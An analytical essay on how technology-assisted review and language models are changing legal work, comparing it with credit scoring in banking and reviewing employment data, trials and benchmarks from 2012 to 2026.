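Technology-assisted review ranks documents much as a scorecard ranks borrowers. Peck described a case in which documents scoring above 50 might include 97% of the relevant ones but make up only a fifth of the collection. Lawyers could safely ignore those below 15 and decide whether the ones in between were worth reading. Freddie Mac had used cut-offs for mortgage applications in a similar way.

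Credit scorecards and document review software differ most in what they learn from. A scorecard learns from whether borrowers repaid, so it can be more accurate than any loan officer. Review software learns from lawyers' opinions, much as the failed mortgage programs copied underwriters. Copying works better in document review because relevance is itself a legal judgement, and the aim is to apply the view of the lawyer in charge. Few of Verizon's 225 reviewers knew much about the business or the legal strategy, and each had a slightly different idea of what mattered, whereas software can apply one informed lawyer's idea to every document.

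Relevance also depends on the dispute, so lawyers must train the software again for each case and have no equivalent of the FICO score, which any lender could buy. But they can easily check the software by reading a sample of the documents it rejected, whereas a lender can find out whether it was right to refuse a loan only by making it.

Technology-assisted review at first let a few experts do the work of many cheaper readers, whereas credit scorecards had let clerks do the work of experts. In MSL's case, senior lawyers did all the training of the software, but according to Remus and Levy, some firms were already passing that task to more junior lawyers by 2017.

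### Susskind's tasks and sources

The British writer Richard Susskind developed a general theory of this division. In *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013), he broke a lawsuit into nine tasks, including document review, legal research, project management, strategy, negotiation and advocacy. He argued that firms should stop giving a whole case to one team and instead send each task to the cheapest option that could do it well enough, such as a paralegal (who does legal work under a lawyer's supervision), a contract lawyer, a firm in a cheaper country or a computer. This extends Babbage's principle to workers outside the firm.

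Susskind had also tried codification. In 1988 he helped launch a program that told users whether Britain's Latent Damage Act 1986 applied to them and whether they had run out of time to sue. Its rules came from Phillip Capper, the leading expert on the Act. Susskind and his son Daniel, an economist, later decided that they had been wrong to think software could match experts only by copying their reasoning. In *The Future of the Professions*, Susskind and Susskind (2018) cite a J.P. Morgan program that scans commercial loan agreements in seconds and reportedly saves 360,000 hours of work a year, equivalent to about 180 full-time staff.

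Dividing legal work also has drawbacks. Someone has to coordinate the pieces, and a person who sees only one piece may not recognise what is important. This matters most in due diligence, when lawyers examine a company before a client buys it. Remus and Levy point out that software could find standard clauses in the company's contracts, but the lawyers were also looking for problems that nobody had anticipated.

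### A forecast from 2017

Remus and Levy wanted to know how much of the work done by lawyers could be taken over by computers. They obtained law firms' invoices to corporate clients from 2012 to early 2015, worth $2.31 billion in 2014 alone, and sorted the billed hours into 13 kinds of task. In firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, document review took up 4.1% of the hours. It took up 8.5% of the time of associates in their first two years and 1.1% of partners' time.

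They then estimated how far the software of the day could reduce each kind of work:

| Likely effect of software | Main tasks | Share of hours | Assumed reduction | Hours lost per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Document review | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5 |
| Moderate | Legal analysis and strategy, drafting, due diligence | 39.7% | 19% | 7.5 |
| Light | Court work, legal writing, advising clients | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8 |

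They calculated that firms that adopted all of it at once would need about 13% fewer hours (the rounded figures in the table give closer to 14%). They thought adoption over five years was more realistic, which would reduce hours by about 2.5% a year.

Document review contributes only a quarter of the forecast saving in lawyers' time. Legal analysis and strategy contributes more, about 5.4 hours in every 100, because it takes up 28.5% of their time, so the forecast depends heavily on the assumed 19% reduction in that work. Remus and Levy based the 19% on a study of exceptions processing at a large bank, apparently the Cabot Bank department where clerks dealt with problem cheques. If so, the figure was probably too high for software alone, because the new technology there cut the number of clerks by only about 11%, and the rest of the fall came from reorganising their jobs.

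The 4.1% comes from invoices that left out contract lawyers, who by then did much of the document review, and lawyers working alone, who made up about 40% of the profession. Remus and Levy assumed in their forecast that the volume of legal work would stay the same, and they considered only the technology they could see coming. They expected software to barely affect legal writing, but language models soon proved them wrong.

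### Lawyers and paralegals by 2022

The market for lawyers was weak before the courts approved review software. The 250 largest American firms laid off 5,259 lawyers in 2009, about 4% of the total, and 8.7% of their associates. Billable hours at a sample of large firms hardly grew between 2010 and 2015, while the number of lawyers in American firms rose by 1% to 2% a year. Remus and Levy therefore blamed the weak market more on an excess of lawyers than on software.

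Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the following decade show no collapse:

| | 2012 | 2022 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyers, jobs | about 760,000 | about 826,000 | +9% |
| Lawyers, median pay | $113,500 | $135,700 | +20% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants, jobs | about 277,000 | about 354,000 | +28% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants, median pay | $47,000 | $59,200 | +26% |

Prices rose by about 27% over the same period, so the typical lawyer's pay fell behind inflation while paralegals' pay roughly kept up. The number of paralegals for every 100 lawyers rose from 36 to 43, as one would expect if firms were passing tasks to cheaper staff, but demand may also have grown faster in practices that employ many paralegals. The pay figures leave out the self-employed, including many partners. The job counts do not separate contract lawyers from associates, so they would not show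 a shift from salaried associates to hourly document reviewers.

### Who may practise law or own a law firm

Banks could let any employee make lending decisions, but law firms have less freedom to delegate. Each American state licenses its own lawyers, and rules against unauthorised practice stop other people from advising clients on the law or representing them in court. Paralegals and software can still do much of the work behind that advice if a lawyer supervises it and takes responsibility.

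The rules on who may practice law are hardest to apply when a company sells directly to the public. LegalZoom, for example, asks customers questions and produces a will or a divorce petition from the answers. Courts have asked whether such a service only records what the customer tells it, as a copyist would, or helps the customer choose and complete the form, which only a lawyer may do. Remus and Levy thought neither answer was ever clearly right.

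One dispute over a document reviewer's pay depended on whether the job still needed a lawyer's skill. David Lola, a contract lawyer licensed in California, reviewed documents in North Carolina for the firm Skadden in 2012 and 2013, according to Farrell Fritz's *What Exactly is The Practice of Law?* (2015). Under American law, employers do not have to pay lawyers overtime for practising law. Lola argued that he was not practising law because he mainly checked which search terms appeared in documents and sorted the documents into categories, as Law and the Workplace's *Second Circuit Revives Contract Attorneys Misclassification Suit* (2015) explains.

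A district judge rejected the claim, but an appeals court revived it in July 2015. Above the Law's *Federal Appeals Court Says Doc Review Is NOT Real Legal Work* quotes the court's reasoning that a reviewer is not practising law when doing "tasks that could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine". Another contract lawyer, William Henig, lost a similar case against the firm Quinn Emanuel. Law and the Workplace's *Federal Court Says Document Review by Contract Attorney Is Exempt Work* (2016) reports that he had marked some documents as "key" and commented on whether others were confidential between lawyer and client, which the court held took professional judgement. Whether the work needed a lawyer's training therefore depended on the task, even when the reviewer was a licensed lawyer.

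Most American states also forbid anyone except lawyers to own a share of a law firm. England and Wales have allowed outside owners under a law passed in 2007. Utah began a trial of looser rules in 2020, and Arizona dropped its ban in 2021. Without outside shareholders, partners have to pay for new technology out of their own profits. If they bill by the hour, software that saves hours also reduces their income. Remus and Levy expected that much of the pressure to automate would come from companies' own legal departments, which gain when the work takes less time.

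## What the banking record predicts for legal work

Credit scoring replaced bankers' judgement fastest where six conditions held:

- Lenders handled many similar cases, such as card accounts.
- Outcomes appeared within months, as when card holders missed payments.
- Errors averaged out, because a few bad loans mattered little to a lender that made thousands.
- The lender bore its own losses, which gave it a reason to check that the scores worked.
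- Nobody needed a licence to decide, so a bank could hand the decision to a clerk or a computer.
- Demand grew as lending became cheaper and easier to offer at a distance.

A statistician needs many similar cases with known outcomes to build a scorecard. A lender with a large portfolio and a stake in the losses is willing to rely on it. Licensing determines who may use it, and how many people keep their jobs depends on demand. Scoring reached mortgages, where defaults were rare and slow to appear, about two decades after credit cards, so a missing condition seems to delay automation more than prevent it.

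Legal work differs most from lending in how errors average out. A lender that makes 1,000 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, expects 50 defaults. If defaults are independent, the number will fall between 36 and 64 about 95% of the time. The lender can cover those losses by charging slightly more. A company facing one lawsuit that could ruin it can't spread a 5% chance of a fatal mistake over many cases.

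Debt-collection lawsuits met most of the conditions long before language models. Companies that buy unpaid debts file huge numbers of nearly identical suits, soon learn whether they will collect, and bear the loss if they don't. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, report that these suits rose in America from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, as technology made them cheap to file. More than 70% of the defendants lose because they never respond. Each defendant has only one case to learn from, and the rules on who may practise law limit who can help. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain New York's response form, which asks defendants whether they wish to invoke the doctrine of "laches". Upsolve sued to protect the volunteers from prosecution and won, but lost that protection on appeal.

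### Seven legal tasks

The table compares seven legal tasks with five of the conditions. It leaves out whether the decision-maker bears the loss, because that depends on who does the work.

| Task | Many similar cases? | Quality or outcome known soon? | Do errors average out? | Can someone without a licence do it? | Does demand grow as cost falls? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document review | Yes, in a large case | Yes, lawyers can check a sample | Mostly | Yes, under a lawyer | Yes |
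| Standard contracts | Yes | No, few ever reach a dispute | Yes, for a company that signs thousands | Yes, for a company's own contracts | Yes |
| Research | Partly | Yes, a lawyer can look up the cases | No | Yes, under a lawyer | Yes |
| Drafting for one dispute or deal | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, under a lawyer | Yes |
| Advice | Few | Rarely | No | Mostly not | Probably, since many people go without |
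| Negotiation | Few | Terms soon, their value much later | No | Sometimes | Limited by the number of deals |
| Advocacy in court | Few | After months or years | No | Rarely | Limited by judges' time |

Document review is the legal work most like consumer lending, followed by standard contracts such as confidentiality agreements. A company that signs 5,000 of these contracts a year may end up in disputes over five, so it rarely learns which clauses were badly written, and most of the mistakes do it no harm.

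Legal research is easy to check, but mistakes can have serious consequences. In 2023, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Looking up each case would have taken minutes. *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* (Fagan, 2025) reports that the judge found six bogus cases, though most of the quoted text was accurate.

Some tasks are also hard to separate from the rest of a job. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, distinguish jobs that an employer can easily split from jobs that it cannot. AI narrows the first kind by taking over some of the tasks, but in the second kind it only helps the person do better. Law firms split off document review decades ago by giving it to contract lawyers. But an advocate questioning a witness has to know both the documents and the law, because the next question depends on the last answer.

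The amount at stake matters as well as the task. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models clients who decide matter by matter whether their lawyers may use AI. Suppose AI saves a client $5,000 and the client thinks it adds a 1% chance of losing whatever is at stake. The client should allow it on matters worth less than $500,000 and forbid it on larger ones. Banks did much the same when they used credit scoring for small business loans and left most large ones to loan officers.

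Who bears the loss from bad legal advice also varies. A law firm that bills by the hour earns its fee whether or not the advice was good, although it risks its reputation and a negligence claim. A company's own legal department works for the party that pays for its mistakes. An injury lawyer who takes a share of the winnings earns less when a case goes badly, and often handles hundreds of similar claims. If the conditions are right, legal departments and these injury lawyers should automate earlier than firms that bill by the hour.

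### Learning from text instead of outcomes

Scorecards learn from repayment records, but language models learn from text, so they can draft an agreement of a kind that comes up once a year. Garicano (2025) notes in lecture slides that language models can also replace the use of tacit knowledge. Software can therefore now be useful even without many similar cases with known outcomes.

But lenders also learned from outcomes whether the software was any good. The failed mortgage programs had copied underwriters whose reasoning nobody had tested. Language models learn largely from what lawyers have written, and few people have tested that against results either. Fagan gives the example of a letter arguing that a dispute belongs in federal court. A model asked for one returns something like the average of the letters it has seen. That is good enough for routine work and better than picking a letter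 at random, but the average letter may not persuade judges.

Curl and colleagues point out that legal services are hard to judge even with hindsight, because a client may win in spite of the lawyer. Lawyers therefore tend to rate the work instead of its results. According to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former lawyers for Google and Meta said in October 2026 that experienced attorneys often preferred AI-drafted patents in blind tests. This is evidence of quality, but a patent is meant to survive a competitor's challenge, which may come ten years later or never.

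Checking a sample helps only those who do a lot of the same work. If a lawyer checks 300 documents and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. A legal department with 5,000 standard contracts a year can check a sample that large, but a lawyer who handles six appeals a year has to check each one in full.

The time needed to check a model's work may therefore matter more in law than the speed at which outcomes became known mattered in banking. If a piece of research takes a lawyer ten hours and checking a model's version takes two, the lawyer saves eight hours. Deciding whether to settle a lawsuit might also take ten hours, but a lawyer who wants to be sure of the model's answer has to go through the same evidence, and may save only one or two. On this reasoning, research should move earlier than its position in the table suggests.

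### When the other side has the same tools

Unlike lending, litigation usually has a professional working for each side. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects depend on how quickly institutions adapt. With Curl, they apply this view to law by separating what lawyers produce, such as motions and contracts, from what clients want, such as a favourable settlement. If both sides can produce more, neither gains an advantage, and the extra work takes up the time saved.

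A standard model of contests shows how this could happen. Two parties fight over a stake *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total legal work. If an hour of work costs *c*, each side does best by buying *V*/(4*c*) hours, so it spends *V*/4 whatever the hourly cost. With $1 million at stake and work at $500 an hour, each buys 500 hours for $250,000. If AI cuts the cost to $50, each buys 5,000 hours, still for $250,000, and the odds remain even. If only one side gets the cheaper hours, it wins 91% of the time, and each spends about $83,000 because the contest is no longer close.

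Real disputes are less extreme. Courts limit the length of filings, and extra work eventually stops affecting the result. Parties would put less of the saving into extra work when effort matters less to the result.

Curl and colleagues take their historical evidence from the exchange of documents before trial. Digital search could have made this exchange cheaper, but each side could also demand too many documents or overwhelm the other with them. Large American companies reported that their average cost of major litigation rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Prices rose about 25% over that period, so the real increase was around 40%. The figures end four years before a court first approved technology-assisted review, so they reflect the growth in email and are little evidence about the software that sorts it.

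Contracts seem to have grown longer too. Merger agreements went from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016, though the law professor John Coates argues that the extra pages deal with real new risks. Someone has to understand those pages before signing, even if AI drafts them for free.

Judges' time is also limited. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by Yonathan Arbel that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by two to five. Without many more judges, courts would take longer, delegate more or make it harder to sue.

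This argument is strong for lawsuits between well-funded parties. It is much weaker for wills, where there is no opponent, and for people sued over debts who never reply, since filing a simple answer could change the result even if the collector also has AI. Curl and colleagues also describe a saving unrelated to legal skill. A 2017 survey found that lawyers, mostly at small firms, collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day and spent much of the rest finding clients and doing administration. If software doubled the paid hours, such a lawyer could halve their hourly rate and earn the same.

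Demand for lawyers also depends heavily on the law itself. Reshef and Slattery (2026), in *Legislation, Regulation and Litigation*, found that legal services grew from 0.53% to 1.15% of American private-sector employment between 1970 and 1990, while lawyers' relative pay rose by 60%. They attribute the growth to new legislation, uncertainty about what it meant, and rules that made losing defendants pay the other side's lawyers. Technology did not explain the growth. Many new statutes could therefore hide the effect of AI on lawyers' jobs, and a decade with few of them could exaggerate it.

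### Fewer lawyers or more people doing legal work

Richard and Daniel Susskind expect machines to take over most professional tasks in the long run. They think clients want a problem solved and care little whether a lawyer solves it. The banking record supports their prediction about tasks, since credit scoring spread to mortgages and small-business loans despite lenders' doubts. But American loan officers kept well-paid jobs, so automating a task does not determine what happens to the people who did it.

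David Autor is more hopeful about workers with less training. According to Curl and colleagues, he argues that AI could let more people do work that now requires an expert, and compares these workers to nurse practitioners, who took on tasks once reserved for doctors. Seven American states have created a new tier of legal providers below lawyers, and ten more are considering one.

Credit scoring is an awkward precedent for the argument that technology can move less-trained workers into better-paid expert work. It let clerks decide loans, but they did not earn a loan officer's pay, and software later replaced most of them. Nurse practitioners kept their gains partly because they have their own licence. In the expertise model, easier entry also lowers pay for those already in the job, so clients and newcomers would benefit at the expense of existing lawyers.

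Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of this in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* They followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months and gave an AI drafting tool to some of them, chosen at random. Ninety-one finished (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). After 90 days, the tool improved drafts by 0.38 standard deviations, enough to lift an average draft above about 65% of the unaided ones. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained most while using it, according to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026).

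All the lawyers then reviewed a draft without AI. Experienced lawyers who had used the tool did 0.45 standard deviations better than those who had not, but the juniors showed no average gain. Only 24 juniors took this test, seven in the comparison group, so the result for juniors is very uncertain. Google supplied the tool and paid for the study. The drafts are consistent with Autor's hope, but every participant was already a qualified lawyer, so the experiment cannot show whether a paralegal could do the work.

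Fagan, a law professor, expects there to be fewer lawyers, and expects those who remain to mostly make value judgements, such as whether a court should overturn a precedent. In the short term, he expects AI to create legal work, for instance over who owns a model's output. He estimates that a 10% rise in productivity would lead an average large firm to cut 300 to 400 associates.

That number looks too high. If the workload stays the same, a 10% rise in productivity reduces the hours needed by 9%, so a firm would need 3,300 associates to cut 300. The ten large firms that Zhang and colleagues list as ranked highest for their use of AI average about 2,030 lawyers, including partners. Even if all the cuts fell on associates, a firm of that size would lose about 185 of them. Fagan may also overestimate how many lawyers society needs for value judgements, since banks' head offices needed only a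 few people to decide how much risk to take.

His argument about control is more persuasive. A client served through a model that the firm owns may stay when the partner leaves, which shifts power from partners to firms. The Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom says in Axios' *AI Threatens Big Law's Talent Pipeline* (2026) that firms are racing to "extract the knowledge of their lawyers" and build it into their systems. Taylor extracted his machinists' knowledge in much the same way.

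### Clients and leading firms

Luis Garicano argued in 2026, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, that AI may also move work back into clients' own organisations by eroding specialists' cost advantage. A specialist firm can spread the cost of its knowledge over many clients, but this advantage shrinks if knowledge becomes cheap.

Zhang and colleagues reply that AI makes outside firms cheaper too. In their model, a company does a type of work itself if it needs more than *F* / (*p* − *c*) units a year, where *F* is the yearly cost of keeping the ability in-house, *p* is the outside price per unit and *c* is the in-house cost per unit. Suppose a contract costs $2,000 outside and $500 inside, and the in-house team costs $300,000 a year. The company needs more than 200 contracts a year to justify the team. If AI cuts the team's cost to $200,000 and the cost per contract to $200, the threshold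 falls to about 111. But if outside firms also halve their price to $1,000, the threshold rises to 250, and fewer companies do the work themselves than before AI.

So Garicano is probably right about high-volume contracts at very large companies, which would exceed either threshold. For smaller companies, work seems more likely to move from expensive firms to cheaper ones.

A legal department also has to trust the result without an outside firm behind it. Zhang and colleagues report that in October 2026 the best system met every requirement on about 25% of tasks in a test of long legal assignments, up from 7% in May. Another model had satisfied 83% of the individual requirements. A model that meets each requirement 83% of the time would meet all of eight only 23% of the time if its errors were independent. Zhang and colleagues work for a company that sells such tests, though this one came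 from the legal AI company Harvey. If systems keep improving as fast as they did between May and October, reliability may not hold clients back for long.

Leading firms may retreat to complex matters, as Christensen thought big banks had done. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the most price-sensitive clients leave first, so a leading firm can raise its prices while losing work. Its average rate can rise even without a price increase. Suppose a firm bills 600 hours of complex work at $1,200 and 400 hours of routine work at $700, for an average of $1,000. If it loses half the routine hours, the average rises to $1,075.

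Complex work may not protect law firms, however. Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *From up or out to up and out* (2026) reports that the Big Four accounting firms, companies' own lawyers and new firms built around AI are already competing for this work. In American car lending, software did better than people, particularly on complex loans. Leading firms are probably safest where a mistake would cost far more than their fee, because a client with $1 billion at stake has little reason to risk it to save $1 million on lawyers.

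### Predictions to 2030

Banking also gives a rough timetable. Automated underwriting took about seven years to reach two-thirds of American home mortgages, and small-business scoring took about three to reach most large banks. At those rates, counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the legal tasks that best meet the conditions should move between 2026 and the end of 2029.

| Prediction | Where to check it |
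| --- | --- |
| By the end of 2027, software does the first reading in most large American document reviews. By the end of 2029, it handles two-thirds of large companies' standard contracts, and people see only the exceptions. | Surveys of law firms and legal departments |
| By May 2030, there are fewer than 43 paralegals for every 100 lawyers, the 2022 figure. | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| In 2029, large firms hire fewer new graduates per partner than in 2022, but their starting pay keeps up with inflation. | Surveys of law graduates |
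| In May 2030, the number of American lawyers is within 10% of the 826,000 in 2022. | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| From 2022 to 2030, the median lawyer's pay grows no faster than the typical worker's, while partners' profits at the largest firms grow faster. | Bureau of Labor Statistics and firms' reported profits |
| By 2029, the largest firms bill a smaller share of companies' outside legal hours than in 2022, at higher average rates. | Surveys of billing and corporate spending |
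| By 2029, federal civil filings are higher than in 2022, and large firms bill at least as many hours on litigation. | Court records and billing surveys |

The banking record suggests that paralegals will gain work from lawyers and then lose it to software, as credit clerks did with work from loan officers. But paralegals may never gain that work, because language models can gather and summarise a file and also judge it. Contract lawyers who review documents should lose work sooner, but the official figures don't count them separately.

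New graduates should feel the change before experienced lawyers do, because firms can cut hiring without dismissing anyone. Gradudates' pay may still hold up, because a firm that hires 30 graduates instead of 50 can be choosier, and each of them will spend less time on easy work.

The prediction about litigation comes from Curl and colleagues' arms-race argument, and banking offers no precedent for it. If hours billed on lawsuits fall while filings stay level, that would be evidence against their argument.

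The prediction about the number of lawyers is the least secure. It is based on the number of credit analysts, which fell by only 7% in 22 years, and on the licence that lawyers need and bankers never did. But scorecards improved slowly over decades, while the best score on Harvey's test more than tripled in five months. If the number of lawyers falls by a quarter by 2030, banking will have been a poor guide to the speed of the change, even if it correctly indicated which tasks would go first.

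## What has happened to legal work since ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

Most of these predictions run to 2029 or 2030, but the first four years since ChatGPT's release provide some evidence. In experiments, AI makes people much faster at legal work, and newer models also make them better at it. Courts, law firms and hiring have changed too, but how much of that is due to AI is less clear.

### Trials with law students

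Researchers mostly run experiments on AI and legal work with law students, who will soon do an associate's work and are easier to recruit than lawyers. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first randomised trial, published as *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They gave 59 students realistic assignments, with or without GPT-4, and graded the work without knowing whether GPT-4 had been used. Students with GPT-4 were consistently much faster, but their work was only slightly better, and not on every assignment. Where it improved, the weakest students gained most.

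Later models also improved the quality of legal work. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons step by step before answering, and Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources it retrieves. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, each student did two assignments with each tool and two without AI. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that 127 students took part and that both tools substantially improved the work on four of the six assignments.

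Productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the assignments. At unchanged quality, this means that the same work takes 33% to 57% less time. Remus and Levy had assumed in 2017 that software would save only 5% of the time lawyers spent on legal writing.

Models have improved a lot since these trials, so students would probably gain more today. Practising lawyers might gain less than students, because they already know their field.

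### Reviewing debt cases

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes an AI assistant that Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County for debt-collection lawsuits. Only 6% of defendants sued there over a debt respond. When they do not, the company that bought the debt asks for a default judgment, a win without a trial. The court receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen requirements.

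The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4%, for instance because the debt was too old to sue over, and awarded less money in 10%.

For each requirement, the assistant retrieves the relevant pages and picks out quotations. The software checks that each quotation appears in the file, and then the model (GPT-4.1) recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the passages. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly gave some of them the assistant, and asked each student to review 12 cases. Those with the assistant were about 26% faster and more accurate.

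| Requirement | Student alone | Assistant alone | Student with assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of last payment, and debt not too old | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn statement | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |
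| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

Unlike the lending studies, this study compared a person, a model, and a person using the model on the same cases. Students using the assistant were on average about five percentage points more accurate than students working alone, but only about one point more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few in cases that unaided students got right.

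The assistant saved the most time, up to 34%, when the reader had to search many pages for a fact. It saved only 7% on finding evidence of the agreement, which is usually in one place. This supports the idea that the time needed to check an answer determines how much a lawyer gains from AI. Worledge and colleagues also describe an earlier trial with 206 law students, in which highlighting the important passages of a complaint cut the time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. AI summaries of the complaints saved no time, perhaps because readers still had to check them against the original.

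After a little training, students using the assistant did well at a task the court gives to attorneys, and the court is considering giving it to clerks instead. If it does, cheaper staff will have replaced more expensive staff on that task, which is the most direct sign of deskilling. But the trial did not compare the students with the court's attorneys under equal conditions. The students had a checklist and ten minutes per case, while the attorneys have no such checklist and about four minutes.

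### How often AI can finish the job alone

Unlike a student, who can correct the assistant's mistakes, a client who wants to do without a lawyer needs work that is right the first time. Harvey designed its Legal Agent Benchmark to test whether AI can produce such work. In one task, the model reads the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy, finds the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and writes a report for the deal team. The model passes only if the report meets every criterion on a list.

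In October 2026, the best model passed about a quarter of the benchmark's tasks. Harvey has since revised the benchmark, so newer scores are not comparable with that result. On the new version, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first on 19 November, with a pass rate of 27.1%. The model took about half an hour and cost $10.55 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.3% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 5.0%.

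Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a check for invented facts and fails any work containing one that would mislead the reader on a substantive point. OpenAI's model for lawyers, Astra for Law 6.2, scored highest at 20.8%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 15.0%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7.2% and averaged 0.75 serious invented facts per task, compared with 0.06 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria, although these scores look low. If a task has 35 criteria and a model's errors are independent, a model that meets each criterion 96.3% of the time misses 1.3 on average and passes 27% of tasks. To pass 90%, it would have to meet each criterion 99.7% of the time. A lawyer who knew which point was missing could probably fix it in minutes, but finding it may mean checking the whole report.

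Neither leaderboard reports how often a lawyer would meet every criterion, so a 27% pass rate does not show that models do worse than associates. The judges are also language models, which may miss things a partner would notice.

Models still make many mistakes on standard contracts. Zhang and colleagues report that the best model earned 58% of the available credit on ContractBench, a set of 350 contract-review tasks. The seven models tested averaged 64% on commercial leases and 50% on research partnerships. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, which helped build ContractBench and publishes two other legal benchmarks. If the scores are right, software will have to improve a lot by 2029 to handle two-thirds of large companies' standard contracts without a person.

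### People who sue without a lawyer

A person who represents themselves in court needs only something better than they could write alone. Zhang and colleagues studied civil cases in 89 federal court districts, excluding prisoners' petitions. From 2005 to 2022, between 9.5% and 12.1% of these cases had at least one party without a lawyer. The share was 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

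To separate AI from other influences, they compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts. Prisoners rarely have access to a chatbot, and about nine in ten already represented themselves. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new way of recording cases, cancels out when one change is subtracted from the other. Compared with 2022, self-representation outside prison had risen relative to self-representation among prisoners by 0.3 percentage points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. The 2025 estimate is larger than the actual rise of 5.2 points because self-representation among prisoners fell. It had been falling slowly for a decade, and allowing for that trend reduces the estimate to 5.7 points.

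The types of case also point to AI. Self-representation rose most where someone has to write a complaint from scratch:

| Type of case | Plaintiffs without a lawyer, 2010–2022 average | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% |
| Other claims under federal statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% |
| Property | 20.2% | 24.7% |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Social security | 6.4% | 4.0% |

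In California's small claims courts, where the plaintiff fills in a one-page form, filings did not rise at all.

The timing fits too, since ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 40 million in fiscal 2023 to 490 million in 2025. But other things changed in 2025, and some affected prisoners differently from everyone else. For example, many detainees filed petitions during that year's surge in immigration enforcement, which raised the share of immigration plaintiffs without a lawyer by 17 points from 2022. There were about 14,000 more self-represented cases in 2025 than there would have been if the overall share had stayed at its 2022 level, and immigration seems to account for only about 2,000 of them.

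Many of the people who now file their own suits would probably not have sued otherwise, and most do not seem to have come from lawyers' existing clients. Cases in which every party had a lawyer also grew, by 21% between 2022 and 2025. Household spending on legal services was 12.1% above its pre-pandemic trend in 2025, though it had already been 8.7% above in 2021.

Zhang and colleagues mention evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often. But each complaint still takes up the court's time, and the defendant usually has to pay a lawyer.

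The number of non-prisoner cases in these districts rose by 29% from 2022 to 2025, so the prediction of more federal lawsuits seems likely to hold. But the rise is weak evidence for the arms-race argument behind that prediction, because 2022 was a low year and filings in 2025 were only about 4% higher than in 2019.

### Law firms and their corporate clients

Companies' legal departments have not visibly taken work back from law firms. In-house lawyers made up 22.8% of lawyers employed in the private sector in 2010, 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. Industries that adopted AI faster did not hire more in-house lawyers than other industries. Hiring is a weak test, because the data stop in 2024 and a department that uses AI may do more work without hiring.

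The 100 highest-earning American law firms reported 13.0% more revenue in 2025. Zhang and colleagues had data on hours for 50 of these firms. At those 50, billable hours rose by only 0.1%, while the rates clients paid rose by about 9%. Rates and hours account for about nine of the 13 percentage points. The rest may come from fixed fees, foreign offices or differences between the two groups of firms.

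Losing routine work can raise a firm's average rate even if its prices stay the same. For example, a firm might charge $1,200 an hour for complex work and $700 for routine work, and spend 60% of its hours on complex work. To raise its average rate by 9% without raising prices, it would have to increase that share to 78% in a single year. That seems unlikely, so the firms probably raised their prices too.

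Billed hours grew faster at cheaper firms. Midsize firms billed roughly 5% more hours in the second half of 2025. Standard rates were around $600 an hour outside the top group of firms and over $1,000 within it. This matches the prediction that the largest firms would bill a smaller share of the hours at higher rates.

But AI may have little to do with it, because clients were moving work to cheaper firms before 2022. By 2022, large firms billed 12% fewer hours on patent litigation than in 2019, and those hours fell only about 3% further by 2025. Models do comparatively well on patent and tax work, yet most of the decline in those fields came before lawyers had ChatGPT. Hours on general litigation rose by about 9% between 2022 and 2025, as predicted.

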